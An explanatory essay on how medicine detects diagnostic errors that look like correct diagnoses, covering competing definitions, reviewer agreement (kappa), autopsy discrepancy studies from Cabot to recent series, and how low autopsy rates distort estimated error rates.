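# How medicine learned to measure diagnostic errors that look like correct diagnoses

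## What counts as a diagnostic error and why many go unnoticed

A diagnostic error is a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis. Some errors are discovered within days because the patient gets worse or a test contradicts the diagnosis. Others are never noticed because the chart is coherent, the doctor is confident and nobody checks, so the case is recorded as a correct diagnosis. These unrecognised errors are hard to count because the people who made them don't know there is anything to report. Over about a century, doctors and researchers have developed several ways to find them. Pathologists compare diagnoses with what they see at autopsy, second readers re-examine scans and tissue slides, and reviewers go through patient records. Researchers also follow patients after the diagnosis, analyse malpractice claims and give clinicians test cases with known answers. Some of these methods may also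 apply to AI systems, which can produce work that looks finished but is wrong.

The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) published a typical case on its patient-safety website. *Autopsy Revelation* (Shojania, 2004) describes a 45-year-old man with a developmental delay who came to an emergency department with sudden, severe abdominal pain. His mother answered questions for him. The pain had started in the upper middle of the abdomen and moved to the right side and flank. It resembled an episode the year before that doctors had attributed to renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone. He had a slightly fast pulse and mild tenderness in the upper abdomen, but none over the kidneys. The physician diagnosed renal colic but considered gallstones possible, and planned an ultrasound if the pain did not respond to treatment or if blood tests suggested a liver or gallbladder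 problem.

Neither happened. An injection of the painkiller ketorolac relieved his pain significantly, as did a second one two hours later. His blood tests were normal, and his urine wasn't tested because he had flushed the sample away. He went home with a prescription for more painkillers, advice to drink plenty of water and a strainer to catch the stone. The next morning his mother found him without a pulse. The autopsy showed a perforated stomach ulcer and widespread peritonitis, inflammation of the lining of the abdomen.

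Until that autopsy, the diagnosis looked correct in the record. The history fitted, the treatment relieved the pain, and the physician had planned an ultrasound in case it didn't. The plan was flawed because a painkiller can dull pain from many causes. Relief was therefore poor evidence for a kidney stone, yet under the plan it made the ultrasound unnecessary. Shojania attributes the mistake partly to anchoring (holding on to a first impression) and premature closure (deciding too early and then seeing every finding as consistent).

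### How an error stays hidden

Many hidden errors presumably end less badly, which helps keep them hidden. People often recover regardless of the diagnosis, as the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine pointed out in *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report that much later research takes as its starting point. Sometimes the treatment also works against the true disease. If a doctor mistakes pneumonia for bronchitis and prescribes an antibiotic that treats the pneumonia, the patient's recovery seems to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

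KevinMD's *How should physicians hear back about their diagnostic errors* (2019), an essay on a website for physicians, describes how misdiagnosed patients who do not recover may seek emergency care or a second opinion elsewhere, and the first physician never hears of it. That physician's records may not reveal the error either, since a patient typically has a separate record with each clinician or facility. An autopsy could show whether the diagnosis was correct, but in 1994, the last year with national US figures, pathologists performed one after fewer than 6% of non-forensic deaths.

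AHRQ's (2022) form for reporting diagnostic events includes a question about how the correct diagnosis came to light. The options include symptoms that did not resolve, a deterioration, a colleague with "fresh eyes", a move to another ward, a planned follow-up, a chance discovery, a lawsuit, and a death with an autopsy. Nearly all of these require that the patient stays ill or that someone looks again, so an error goes unreported if the patient recovers and nobody reviews the diagnosis.

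Doctors therefore learn little about how often they are right. Gordon Schiff, a Boston internist, has called diagnosis a largely "open-loop" system, one that acts without measuring the result; according to HealthDay's *Physicians Lack Feedback on Accuracy of Diagnoses*, he found no systematic way for clinicians to learn how their diagnoses turned out. The feedback that does arrive tends to be bad news. The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *Feedback, on the Learning Curve to Improved Diagnosis* quotes Schiff and a colleague on emergency doctors, for whom the question "Remember that patient you saw last week?" is enough to set the heart racing. A doctor who hears nothing can easily take the silence for success. That matters for later patients, because, as KevinMD explains, too much confidence may lead to too few tests and too little confidence to too many. (Researchers have since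 measured doctors' confidence against their accuracy with written test cases.)

Asking doctors about diagnostic errors reveals only the ones someone has noticed. Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, asked physicians across the United States to describe three diagnostic errors they had seen or committed, and collected 583 usable cases from 283 respondents. Only 30% were the reporter's own errors; 68% were errors the reporter had seen others make. This is partly because every doctor has many colleagues, and it may also be partly because doctors are reluctant to report their own errors, even in an anonymous survey. But it also fits the observation by Singh, Bradford and Goeschel (2020), in *Operational measurement of diagnostic safety*, that clinicians are often unaware of the errors they make.

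### Five definitions and one case

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a diagnostic error. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, set out five widely used definitions and conclude that none has become universal.

Graber and colleagues' *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) gives the oldest of the five definitions. It defines an error by its result, a diagnosis that was wrong, missed or unintentionally delayed, judged by better information that arrives later. Schiff and colleagues also require that a "mistake or failure in the diagnostic process" led to that result. Hardeep Singh, a patient-safety researcher in Houston, requires a missed opportunity but not harm to the patient. An opportunity was missed if someone could have done something different, on the evidence available at the time, to reach the right diagnosis sooner.

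The National Academies returned to defining diagnostic error by its result, from the patient's perspective. Under their definition, an error is a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the health problem or to communicate that explanation to the patient. AHRQ then combined this definition with the one before it into the "diagnostic safety event", which is either a missed opportunity or an accurate diagnosis that was never communicated to the patient.

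*The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a patient with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C. Physician A diagnoses uncomplicated influenza. Two days later the temperature is 38.9°C, and physician B orders a chest X-ray and diagnoses pneumonia. If the pneumonia was already there on the first day but gave no sign that a competent examination would have picked up, physician A's diagnosis was wrong, but not because of a poor examination.

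| Definition | What makes it an error | Verdict on the undetectable pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graber and colleagues | A wrong, missed or delayed diagnosis, judged later | Error, of the "no-fault" kind |
| Schiff and colleagues | A failure in the process that leads to one | No error |
| Singh | A missed opportunity on the evidence of the time | No error |
| National Academies | No accurate and timely explanation, or none that reached the patient | Error on the wording, though "timely" leaves room for argument |
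| AHRQ | A missed opportunity, or a diagnosis that did not reach the patient | No event |

Small changes to the facts can change whether a case counts as an error. If physician A could have heard crackles in the lungs but never listened to the chest, all five definitions count this as an error. If the pneumonia began only on the second day, influenza was a reasonable diagnosis on the first, though the patient may still feel that physician A got it wrong. The X-ray on day three can look the same in every version of the case, which makes errors hard to count. Zwaan and Singh warn that a broad definition tends to overestimate the problem because many diseases take time to become diagnosable.

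Singh's definition would exclude seven of the 100 errors that Graber and colleagues analysed, because those seven were purely no-fault errors. That is a modest difference, but the cases came from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, so the share in ordinary practice could be quite different. Counting faulty reasoning as error, rather than only wrong diagnoses, changes the total much more. In a Dutch study that the National Academies describe, four internists reviewed the records of 247 patients with shortness of breath. They found faults in diagnostic reasoning in 66% of the cases, nearly five times the 13.8% that had diagnostic errors. In 4% of the cases there was an error without any fault in the reasoning.

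In an interview on PSNet, AHRQ's patient-safety site, Schiff describes process errors, wrong diagnoses and harm as three overlapping circles. All three occurred in the case of a woman who had a breast removed for cancer she did not have, after a biopsy mix-up. Drawing blood from the wrong patient is also a process error, but staff usually repeat the test and no wrong diagnosis or harm results.

The broad sense of diagnostic error (missed, wrong or delayed) is the better starting point for finding unrecognised errors. An autopsy or a second reading can show that a diagnosis did not match the disease, but not, by itself, whether the doctor should have known. Such a check first reveals a discrepancy, a disagreement between the diagnosis and a later finding or opinion. Somebody then has to judge whether the discrepancy is an error and whether anyone could have avoided it. Shojania cautions that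 a missed diagnosis found at autopsy may reflect an atypical illness or the limits of what medicine can detect in a living patient. Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a disease that would never have harmed the patient. The National Academies do not class it as an error, partly because it is virtually impossible to tell whether it has happened in an individual patient.

### The terms of measurement

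Judging a diagnosis wrong requires comparing it with a reference standard, the best available evidence of the truth, such as an autopsy, a biopsy, the later course of the illness, or sometimes just the opinion of an expert panel. According to Shojania, the great majority of patients never have the "gold standard" examination that would confirm their diagnosis, and doctors lose sight of how often a diagnosis rests on a clinical impression and a few basic blood tests. Reference standards can also be wrong, so the result depends partly on which standard is chosen.

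An error rate is the number of errors found divided by the number of diagnoses that could have been wrong. A National Academies committee wanted to calculate a rate for the United States, using every occasion for a diagnosis in a year as the denominator, but abandoned the attempt because the research could not support an estimate. It found that each method of detecting errors covers a different group of patients. For example, autopsies cover only people who have died, and malpractice claims cover only people who file one. The committee still concluded, from the evidence as a whole rather than a calculation, that most people will experience at least one diagnostic error in their lifetime.

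Sensitivity is the share of errors that a method detects. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a wrong diagnosis, and doctors find 40 of these errors by ordering further tests for the 100 patients they feel unsure about, the sensitivity of this check is 40%. In practice nobody could calculate this, because nobody would know that 100 patients had a wrong diagnosis.

The same example shows selective verification, which means checking only some cases, chosen in a way related to whether they are wrong. The error rate is 40% among the patients whose diagnoses the doctors checked. If the hospital divides those 40 known errors by all 1,000 patients, it gets 4%. The true rate is 10%, because the doctors also misdiagnosed 60 of the 900 patients whose diagnoses they felt sure of and did not check, and the hospital's records list those 60 diagnoses as correct.

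Even with a good reference standard, reviewers are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a decision as more obviously wrong once the outcome is known. Zwaan and Singh describe an expert panel discussing a 48-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Her doctor considered a bowel obstruction, talked it over with her, and chose to try a constipation medicine first and spare her a CT scan. She came back the next day with an obstruction from a hernia at the navel and needed an operation. Had it been constipation, most people would have called the decision good practice. The panel said that whether it was an error depended on how likely an obstruction had looked on the first day, but knowing the outcome distorts that estimate. Zwaan and Singh suggest that reviewers rate their certainty on a scale instead of answering yes or no. The AHRQ form uses a similar approach, with three levels from "definitely"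 to "uncertain".

Since so much rests on judgement, researchers often have two people review the same cases and report how well they agree. Raw agreement flatters them. When errors are rare, two reviewers who each say "no error" most of the time will agree often without any skill at all. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each call 10% of cases errors and agree on 90% of all cases. By chance alone, they would both say "error" in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases and both say "no error" in 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. In 100 cases, each reviewer flags ten as errors, and the other reviewer flags only five of those ten.

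Values like that are normal. When two of the investigators in the survey by Schiff and colleagues independently sorted 60 cases by the step at which the diagnosis had gone wrong, kappa was 0.58. In a large review of hospital records from Utah and Colorado, cited by the National Academies, kappa was about 0.40 for whether medical care had injured the patient and only 0.19 to 0.24 for whether the injury involved negligence. Reviews that apply explicit written criteria reach around 0.80. But a high kappa doesn't guarantee that the reviewers are right, because reviewers who read the same misleading chart can make the same mistake. Two reviewers given the renal colic record as it stood at discharge might have agreed completely that the diagnosis was sound.

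## Autopsy studies and the errors they found

The autopsy of the man with supposed renal colic overturned the diagnosis because the pathologist examined his stomach directly. Researchers can't tell from one such case how often doctors are wrong, so they compare diagnoses with autopsy findings across a series of deaths.

Autopsy studies first establish the clinical diagnosis, meaning what the doctors believed before the autopsy. AHRQ's *Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*, the summary of a large review from 2002, covers only studies that took this diagnosis from the clinicians' autopsy request form or from the researchers' own reading of the chart. It excludes studies that relied on death certificates alone. Hill and Anderson complained in *The Autopsy Crisis Reexamined* (1991) that doctors tend to fill in death certificates hurriedly and that most are unsure what "underlying cause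 of death" means.

In an autopsy, the pathologist examines the outside of the body, inspects the internal cavities and organs, and studies tissue samples under a microscope. Researchers compare the main disease or cause of death found at autopsy with the clinical diagnosis. They classify any discrepancy by how important the missed disease was and whether knowing about it would have helped the patient.

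Most recent studies use a classification, often slightly modified, that Lee Goldman and colleagues in Boston published in 1983. In the table below, the examples for Classes I and II are real cases from a Pretoria hospital, taken from the 51 pairs of diagnoses listed in *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (Khaba, Maaga and Kgokong, 2026). The examples for Classes III and IV are invented.

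| Class | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I (major) | A missed main disease or cause of death whose discovery in life might have changed treatment and prolonged survival | Doctors diagnosed diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood; the autopsy showed bacterial meningitis |
| II (major) | A missed main disease or cause of death whose discovery would not have changed treatment or survival | Doctors diagnosed a pulmonary embolus, a clot in the lungs; the autopsy showed pancreatic cancer |
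| III (minor) | A missed diagnosis related to the final illness but not a direct cause of death | A small, unnoticed deposit of cancer in the adrenal gland of a patient who died of known lung cancer |
| IV (minor) | Any other missed minor diagnosis | Silent gallstones in a patient who died of a stroke |

Many researchers add a Class V for cases in which the clinical and autopsy diagnoses agree. Studies define the minor classes differently. Khaba and colleagues use Class IV for diagnoses unrelated to the death, but *Concordance between clinical diagnoses and autopsies anatomopathological findings* (Franco, Barbosa and Redondo, 2024) uses it for minor diagnoses that affect the prognosis or contribute to death. Major errors are easier to compare, though whether an error is Class I or Class II depends on what would have happened if the doctors had known the correct diagnosis. Reviewers have to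 guess this after learning how the patient died, which can introduce hindsight bias.

### Cabot's 3,000 autopsies

Richard Cabot (1912), a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, carried out the first well-known study of this kind in the United States, reviewing the reports of 3,000 autopsies. He wanted to identify where diagnosis was likely to go wrong, including both classic mistakes that doctors kept making and ones less familiar to the profession. He also argued that some common diseases are hard to detect however carefully a doctor watches for them, so he did not attribute every discrepancy to carelessness. He began to work out a "ratio of accessibility" for each disease, which is close to what researchers now call the sensitivity of clinical diagnosis.

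The paper was controversial. *The Case of Richard Cabot* (1990), a short biography in the textbook *Clinical Methods*, reprints part of his reply to a Chicago physician who had called him too pessimistic. Cabot answered that if the critic let an independent pathologist check 3,000 diagnoses, he would find the facts no less unpleasant. He wrote that even a scrupulous examination often fails to reveal acute pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), and that the best diagnosticians sometimes overlook narrowed heart valves. In another study, of 1,000 autopsies, Cabot found 40% of clinical diagnoses inaccurate or incorrect, according to Franco and colleagues.

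Hill and Anderson describe how Cabot's remark about a "humiliating proportion" of wrong diagnoses led other doctors to press for more autopsies, and the share of US hospital deaths with an autopsy rose slowly to a peak of about half in 1950. Cabot also compared diagnoses with autopsy findings in public, at his clinicopathological conference. A physician received the history of a patient who had died and worked out the diagnosis aloud while the audience questioned the reasoning, and the autopsy provided the answer (Proto magazine, 2011). These conferences taught doctors a good deal about individual cases, but they could not show whether diagnosis in general was getting better.

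### Boston and Zurich

By the 1980s many doctors believed that new technology had made autopsies unnecessary, which Shojania considers perhaps the most important reason for their decline. Goldman and colleagues tested that belief at the Peter Bent Brigham Hospital in Boston. They randomly selected 100 autopsies from each of the years 1960, 1970 and 1980, and classified the discrepancies between the diagnoses made before death and the autopsy findings. If better tests had reduced missed diagnoses, the error rate should have fallen from one sample to the next.

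In each period, about 10% of autopsies revealed a Class I error, and roughly another 12% revealed a major error that would not have changed the outcome. Shapiro, Warburton and colleagues soon responded to the study with a letter, *The Value of the Autopsy*, which cited a similar figure from 1919. In that survey of 600 consecutive autopsies, 8% showed "gross errors" of omission that would have changed the treatment.

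A later study at a Zurich hospital, *Diagnostic errors in three medical eras* (Sonderegger-Iseli, 2000), used nearly the same design but found that major errors had fallen by half. It examined 100 randomly selected deaths from each of 1972, 1982 and 1992. *Diagnostic errors in the new millennium* (2012) added 100 medical patients who died in 2002 and found that major errors had halved again. The table combines these results with yearly figures for both hospitals from *The Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure* (Shojania, Burton and McDonald, 2002), the full report behind the AHRQ summary.

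| Hospital and year | Deaths with an autopsy | Class I errors | All major errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston, 1960 | 75% | 8% | 22% |
| Boston, 1970 | 71% | 12% | 23% |
| Boston, 1980 | 38% | 11% | 21% |
| Zurich, 1972 | 94% | 16% | 30% |
| Zurich, 1982 | 89% | 9% | 18% |
| Zurich, 1992 | 89% | 7% | 14% |
| Zurich, 2002 | 54% | 2% | 7% |

Diagnosis in Zurich improved most for infectious diseases, where doctors had been weakest. In 1972 they recognised only 25% of the infectious diseases that autopsies revealed; by 1992 they recognised 86%. Sonderegger-Iseli credits better clinical skills and new procedures such as ultrasound and endoscopy. Cancer diagnosis was already good in 1972 and hardly changed. Minor errors doubled from 23% to 46%, so a hospital that counted all discrepancies together could easily have missed the improvement.

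Chance is one possible reason Boston saw no change. With 100 autopsies per sample, the 95% confidence interval for Class I errors in Boston (the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well) ran from 4% to 16% in 1960 and from 6% to 19% in 1980, so the study could have missed a real fall of several percentage points. Another possible reason is that Boston's autopsy rate halved over the period, while Zurich's stayed near 90% until 1992. If doctors mostly request autopsies in puzzling cases, a falling autopsy rate can hide an improvement in diagnosis.

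A third hospital fits that pattern. *Misdiagnosis at a university hospital in 4 medical eras* (1996) reports on 400 random autopsies at a German university hospital, 100 each from 1959, 1969, 1979 and 1989. About 10% revealed a serious misdiagnosis in each of those years, while the hospital's autopsy rate fell from 88% to 36%. But the study counted a misdiagnosis only if doctors had diagnosed a disease the patient did not have and had harmed the patient by missing the real one, so its rates are not directly comparable with those for major errors in Zurich.

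### Pooling the series

Shojania and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically. They published their analysis in the 2002 report for AHRQ and again, with somewhat different figures, in a medical journal in 2003. The 2003 version covers 53 autopsy series from 45 studies over about 40 years. The median rate of major errors was 23.5%, and individual series ranged from 4.1% to 49.8%. For Class I errors, the median was 9.0% and the range was 0% to 20.7%.

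These ranges depend on the patients as much as on the doctors. A low Class I rate can mean that the patients were too ill to be saved. The Class I rate of zero comes from a study of 52 children who died in the emergency department of a Canadian hospital. Doctors had missed a major diagnosis in 15% of them, but most of the children had arrived in cardiac arrest, and a correct diagnosis was unlikely to have saved them.

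The team adjusted its estimate of the trend for the mix of patients, the country and the autopsy rate. In the 2003 version, the rate of major errors fell by 19.4% per decade and the rate of Class I errors by 33.4%. These are relative declines, so a Class I rate of 10% would drop to about 6.7% after ten years and 4.4% after twenty. The confidence intervals are wide, from 1.8% to 33.8% for major errors and from 8.4% to 51.6% for Class I errors, so the evidence that the rates fell is much stronger than the evidence for how fast they fell.

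In the 2002 version, the declines were 28.0% for major errors and 26.2% for Class I errors, and the Class I decline was not statistically significant. The two versions apparently drew on different sets of hospitals. The 2002 tables include Class I rates of 29% in Belgrade and 32% among 34 nursing-home residents in Baltimore, both well above the highest rate in the 2003 version. It's a little uncomfortable that the significance of the Class I trend depended on which hospitals were included, though both versions found a decline.

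In its 2003 figures, the team also estimated that 8.4% to 24.4% of autopsies at a US hospital around the year 2000 would reveal a major error, and 4.1% to 6.7% a Class I error. The lower ends apply to a hospital that autopsied every death, where doctors would still have missed a major diagnosis in about one death in twelve. Autopsies also revealed unsuspected complications of treatment in roughly 1–5% of cases, according to AHRQ.

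### Recent series

Three hospitals, all in middle-income countries, have published results since 2024. Their data end in 2018 or 2019, so even the newest papers describe diagnosis before the COVID-19 pandemic.

The largest series comes from Pretoria, South Africa. In *Comparison of Ante-Mortem Clinical Diagnosis and Final Autopsy Diagnosis*, Nevondo, Kekana and colleagues (2024) started with 267 autopsies and analysed the 152 that had a clear diagnosis both before and after death. They found 45 Class I errors (29.6%) and six Class II errors (4%). Women make up two-thirds of the cases, partly because South Africa requires an autopsy after every maternal death. The researchers did not consider how long each patient had been in care, although doctors who had a patient for an hour had much less chance of finding the disease than doctors who had a week.

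Khaba and colleagues later described 51 major errors from the same hospital and largely the same years, but gave the rate as 19.1%. They divided by all 267 autopsies, even those they had excluded because the records were incomplete or the cause of death was uncertain. A hospital makes the same mistake when it divides its known errors by all its patients, including those whose diagnoses were never checked. Dividing by the 152 cases that Nevondo and colleagues could compare gives a rate of 33.6%. Khaba and colleagues consider it notable that their rate is so close to the 19.3% in a recent meta-analysis of intensive-care autopsies, but the two rates are close only because Khaba and colleagues used the larger denominator.

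In Cartagena, Colombia, Franco and colleagues compared doctors' and pathologists' diagnoses in 82 of 136 autopsies and found major discrepancies in 57.3%, most of them Class I. Nearly half of the patients were children. Some discrepancies may reflect missing diagnoses rather than wrong ones. The doctors' diagnosis fell under "symptoms, signs, and abnormal clinical findings", a category for unexplained conditions, in 17 of the 82 cases, while the pathologists' diagnosis did so in only three.

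The highest Class I rate comes from a hospital for tropical diseases in Manaus, in the Brazilian Amazon. Martins, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicopathological diagnostic concordance among autopsied adults living with HIV*, studied 101 adults and found Class I errors in 48 of them. Most involved infections. Doctors had named tuberculosis as the underlying cause of death in 31 patients. Autopsies confirmed it in only 13 of them and found three cases doctors had missed. Pneumocystis pneumonia, a fungal infection of the lungs, was the underlying cause in ten patients, but doctors had recognised it in only one.

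Errors like these leave a coherent chart. Tuberculosis was common at the hospital and its symptoms overlap with those of other infections, so it was a plausible diagnosis for a patient with fever and a cough. Martins and colleagues describe a patient treated for tuberculosis who actually had histoplasmosis, a fungal disease with a different treatment. Still, these patients were unusually difficult to diagnose. Most had severely weakened immune systems, more than half were taking HIV drugs irregularly or not at all, and the hospital lacked some specific tests. The 101 cases are also only a small share of 1,318 deaths, even though the hospital routinely offered families an autopsy.

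None of these rates should be applied to medicine as a whole. Nevondo and colleagues cite European figures of 2–15% for comparison, and Martins and colleagues cite a recent series from a large US hospital with Class I errors in 9.9% of cases, about the same rate Goldman found decades earlier. Published rates of major discrepancy among patients with malignant tumours range from 16.6% to 59%, according to *Usefulness of Pathological Autopsy for Patients With Malignant Tumors*. The recent series do show that doctors in some hospitals still miss a treatable cause of death in a large share of the patients who reach autopsy.

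### When a discrepancy is not a mistake

In autopsy studies, the word "error" covers both mistakes and diseases that the doctors could not reasonably have detected. AHRQ kept the term because it was widely used, although nobody knew what share of the cases were mistakes.

In some entries in the Pretoria list, the doctors' diagnosis and the autopsy finding barely disagree. In one Class I case the doctors had diagnosed an "acute abdomen", a general term for sudden, severe abdominal illness, and the autopsy showed a perforated small bowel. Their diagnosis was correct but incomplete. In a Class II case they had diagnosed obstructive jaundice, and the autopsy showed the kind of pancreatic tumour that causes it. Pneumonia accounts for 14 of the 45 Class I errors, including one in a child whose doctors had diagnosed a kidney tumour. They could have been right about the tumour and still have missed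 the pneumonia.

Coding rules can create discrepancies too. Some researchers avoid judging treatment and survival, and instead count a case as an error if the clinical and autopsy diagnoses fall into different chapters of the International Classification of Diseases. This method is less subjective, but a survey of 272 autopsies in Connecticut found an error rate of 26.8% that included 28 cases where the discrepancy came from moving vaguely described deaths to the injury category or from doctors' failure to code a death as due to alcoholism. Without those cases, the rate drops to 16.5%.

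### When the autopsy is wrong

An autopsy can also fail to give an answer. AHRQ found that the main diagnosis or cause of death remains uncertain in about 1–5% of technically adequate autopsies. Shojania and colleagues list individual series in which the share varies much more: 0.4% at a Danish hospital, 5.2% in a survey of 248 US pathology departments, 25% among heart-surgery patients at Johns Hopkins, and over 40% in some series of fetal deaths. In a Scottish series of 1,000 autopsies, 71 left the clinical question unsolved, and in 20 of these the reason involved missing biochemical or blood tests.

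Researchers usually exclude autopsies with uncertain results, as the Pretoria and Manaus studies both did. This is reasonable, since such autopsies provide nothing to compare the clinical diagnosis with, but it makes the remaining autopsies look more reliable than autopsies in general.

A wrong autopsy diagnosis is harder to deal with than an uncertain one, because it looks like an error by the clinician. Suppose doctors misdiagnose ten of 100 patients who die, and the pathologist identifies all ten but also gets four other cases wrong. The comparison shows 14 discrepancies, so the error rate appears to be 14% when it is really 10%. AHRQ likewise notes that misclassifying even a few percent of autopsies substantially distorts estimates of clinicians' performance. A pathologist can also hide an error by accepting the doctors' wrong diagnosis, perhaps after reading it in the chart, in which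 case the diagnosis is counted as confirmed as correct.

How often autopsies are misinterpreted is largely unknown. In 2002 AHRQ could find only one small study of errors or disagreement in interpreting them. Franco and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the autopsy as a second, fallible opinion. They report the agreement between clinicians and pathologists, a kappa of 0.30, which does not assume that either is right. This reflects the uncertainty in the evidence better, but it doesn't show how often the doctors were wrong, which is what most readers want to know. I think most autopsy findings deserve more trust than this approach gives them. A perforated ulcer, for example, is hard to mistake once the abdomen is open.

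Reviewers' agreement on the error classes is just as poorly studied. AHRQ found only passing mentions of it in autopsy studies and expected it to be fair to moderate at best, judging by similar reviews of medical records. Recent studies do use several reviewers. In Manaus, two evaluators classified each case independently and consulted a third pathologist when they disagreed, with the senior pathologist making the final decision. But the kappas Martins and colleagues report compare the clinicians with the autopsies, not the evaluators with each other. The distinction between Class I and Class II therefore rests on judgements of unknown reliability, and the Class I rate is the figure people most readily quote as a measure of preventable death.

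### Whether the findings improve care

Cabot expected doctors to learn from their mistakes, but the 2002 review found no study that had tested whether performing autopsies and reporting the results to clinicians improves later diagnoses. The team therefore could not estimate whether autopsies are a cost-effective way to reduce errors.

There still seems to be no proper test of whether doctors make fewer errors after learning from autopsies. Martins and colleagues cite a Brazilian study of 284 patients with AIDS in which Class I errors became less common over time. The study attributes the decline partly to lessons from earlier autopsies, but without a comparison group, the effect of those lessons cannot be separated from that of better tests and treatments. *Clinical utility and impact of autopsies on clinical practice among doctors* reports a survey of doctors at a teaching hospital in Ghana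 about their use of autopsies, but doctors' opinions of what they have learned cannot show whether they later made fewer errors.

The older series don't settle the matter either. Zurich autopsied nearly every patient who died, and its errors fell, as one would expect if feedback worked. The German hospital also had autopsy rates above 80% in 1959 and 1969, but its Class I errors rose from 7% to 12%, although samples of 100 are too small to draw much from the increase. A trial could compare departments that receive prompt reports on their autopsied patients with departments that do not. Until someone runs one, it's unclear, as AHRQ noted, how much hospitals need more autopsies and how much they need to make better use of the ones they already perform.

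## Which deaths reach autopsy and how that distorts the error rate

Autopsy studies can count errors only among patients who had an autopsy, and doctors have long objected that these patients are not typical. Shojania and Burton (2004), in *The Persistent Value of the Autopsy*, report that physicians generally attribute the high error rates to this selection. When only about 5% of non-forensic deaths lead to an autopsy, doctors may be requesting it mainly for patients who puzzled them. Pathologists would then find many errors in that 5% even if doctors had diagnosed almost everyone else correctly.

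Selective verification of this kind would make the published rates too high. Selection could also make them too low, since a doctor who suspects a mistake and fears a lawsuit has a reason not to ask for an autopsy. Determining which effect is stronger requires data.

### Comparing hospitals with high and low autopsy rates

Nobody can go back and examine the patients who had no autopsy, so Shojania's team compared hospitals with different autopsy rates. A hospital that autopsies every patient who dies can't select cases, while one that autopsies only 5% can be highly selective. If selection explained the errors, hospitals with high autopsy rates should find far fewer errors per autopsy.

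Shojania, Burton and colleagues (2005), in *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*, give the example of three intensive care units. A British unit that autopsied 8% of the patients who died there found important missed diagnoses in 39% of the autopsies. A French unit with an autopsy rate of 53% found them in 32%, and a Belgian unit with a rate of 93% found them in 26%. The share fell as the autopsy rate rose, but it was still about a quarter in the Belgian unit, where almost every patient who died was autopsied and there was little room for selection.

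The team also used its statistical model of all its autopsy series to estimate the effect of the autopsy rate. In the version that AHRQ summarises, each increase of 10 percentage points in the autopsy rate was associated with a 12% relative fall in major errors. For Class I errors the fall was 7.8%, which could have been chance (p = 0.18). Extending the fitted curve to an autopsy rate of 100% gives an estimate of the error rate a hospital would find with no selection.

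*Changes in Rate of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time*, the team's 2003 paper, estimates that the major error rate at US hospitals ranges from 8.4% of autopsies when every death is autopsied to 24.4% when only 5% are. Selection would then account for about two-thirds of the major error rate at a typical hospital and about two-fifths of the Class I rate. The 2005 paper calls the relationship between autopsy rate and error rate weak. That seems fair for Class I errors but is hard to reconcile with a threefold difference in major errors, so the doctors' objection is partly right.

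But the same estimates imply that most errors go undetected. Out of 100 deaths, the hospital with a 5% autopsy rate would find about one major error (24.4% of five autopsies). If it autopsied all 100 patients, it would find about eight. At the 5% rate, the other seven wrong diagnoses would stay in the patients' records because no autopsy was done to contradict them.

The estimate for a 100% autopsy rate deserves some caution because it is an extrapolation. Few hospitals come close to autopsying everyone, and some of the series that do are unusual, such as one from a Miami trauma centre (97%) and one of road deaths in California (100%). Autopsy rates also fell in the same decades that diagnosis improved, and the model has to separate the two trends. Finally, the autopsy rate shows only how much room doctors had to select cases, and two hospitals with a rate of 30% could select them in quite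 different ways.

Reviewing the charts of patients who had no autopsy is a poor substitute for an autopsy. At one small government hospital, reviewers found major clinical errors in only two of 194 such charts, compared with 19 errors among 141 patients who had an autopsy. The charts alone would have revealed only three of those 19, so the difference is weak evidence that patients with errors were more likely to be autopsied.

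### How sure the doctors were

A more direct test is to ask doctors before the autopsy how sure they are of the diagnosis, then check whether the errors are in the cases they were less sure about. Shojania and colleagues list seven studies that did something like this.

The oldest study, from 75 hospitals in England and Wales in 1959, supports the objection. Doctors requested autopsies more often when they were less certain of the diagnosis, and the autopsy findings differed from their diagnoses more often in those cases. But there were still significant differences in 16% of the cases in which the doctors had been most confident.

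A Swedish department of internal medicine nearly eliminated selection by performing autopsies on 383 (96%) of 400 consecutive deaths (Britton, 1974). The autopsy confirmed the doctors' main cause of death in 57% of cases and showed it to be wrong in 30%. In the remaining 13%, the doctors had not reached a definite diagnosis. They did better when they felt fairly certain and when the patient was under 70, but even with both conditions met, 15% of their diagnoses were wrong. Shojania and colleagues give a figure of 34% for confident diagnoses in patients over 70. The clinicians themselves decided on the final cause of death after seeing the autopsy results, so these high figures aren't due to unsympathetic pathologists.

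In a study of 1,152 autopsies at Edinburgh hospitals between 1975 and 1977, Cameron and colleagues found that doctors' confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy, but about a quarter of the main diagnoses doctors called "fairly certain" were wrong. More time in hospital did not make the diagnosis more accurate. In a second study, at one of the same hospitals in 1978, doctors also recorded whether they thought each autopsy was necessary. Autopsies they considered unnecessary revealed errors as often as those they considered necessary.

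A study at two hospitals in and near Boston in 1984–85 had a similar result. Before each autopsy, clinicians estimated how likely it was to reveal something unexpected. Their estimates had no significant relationship to the major surprises that pathologists found. The study included 233 autopsies, so it could have missed a moderate relationship, but probably not a strong one.

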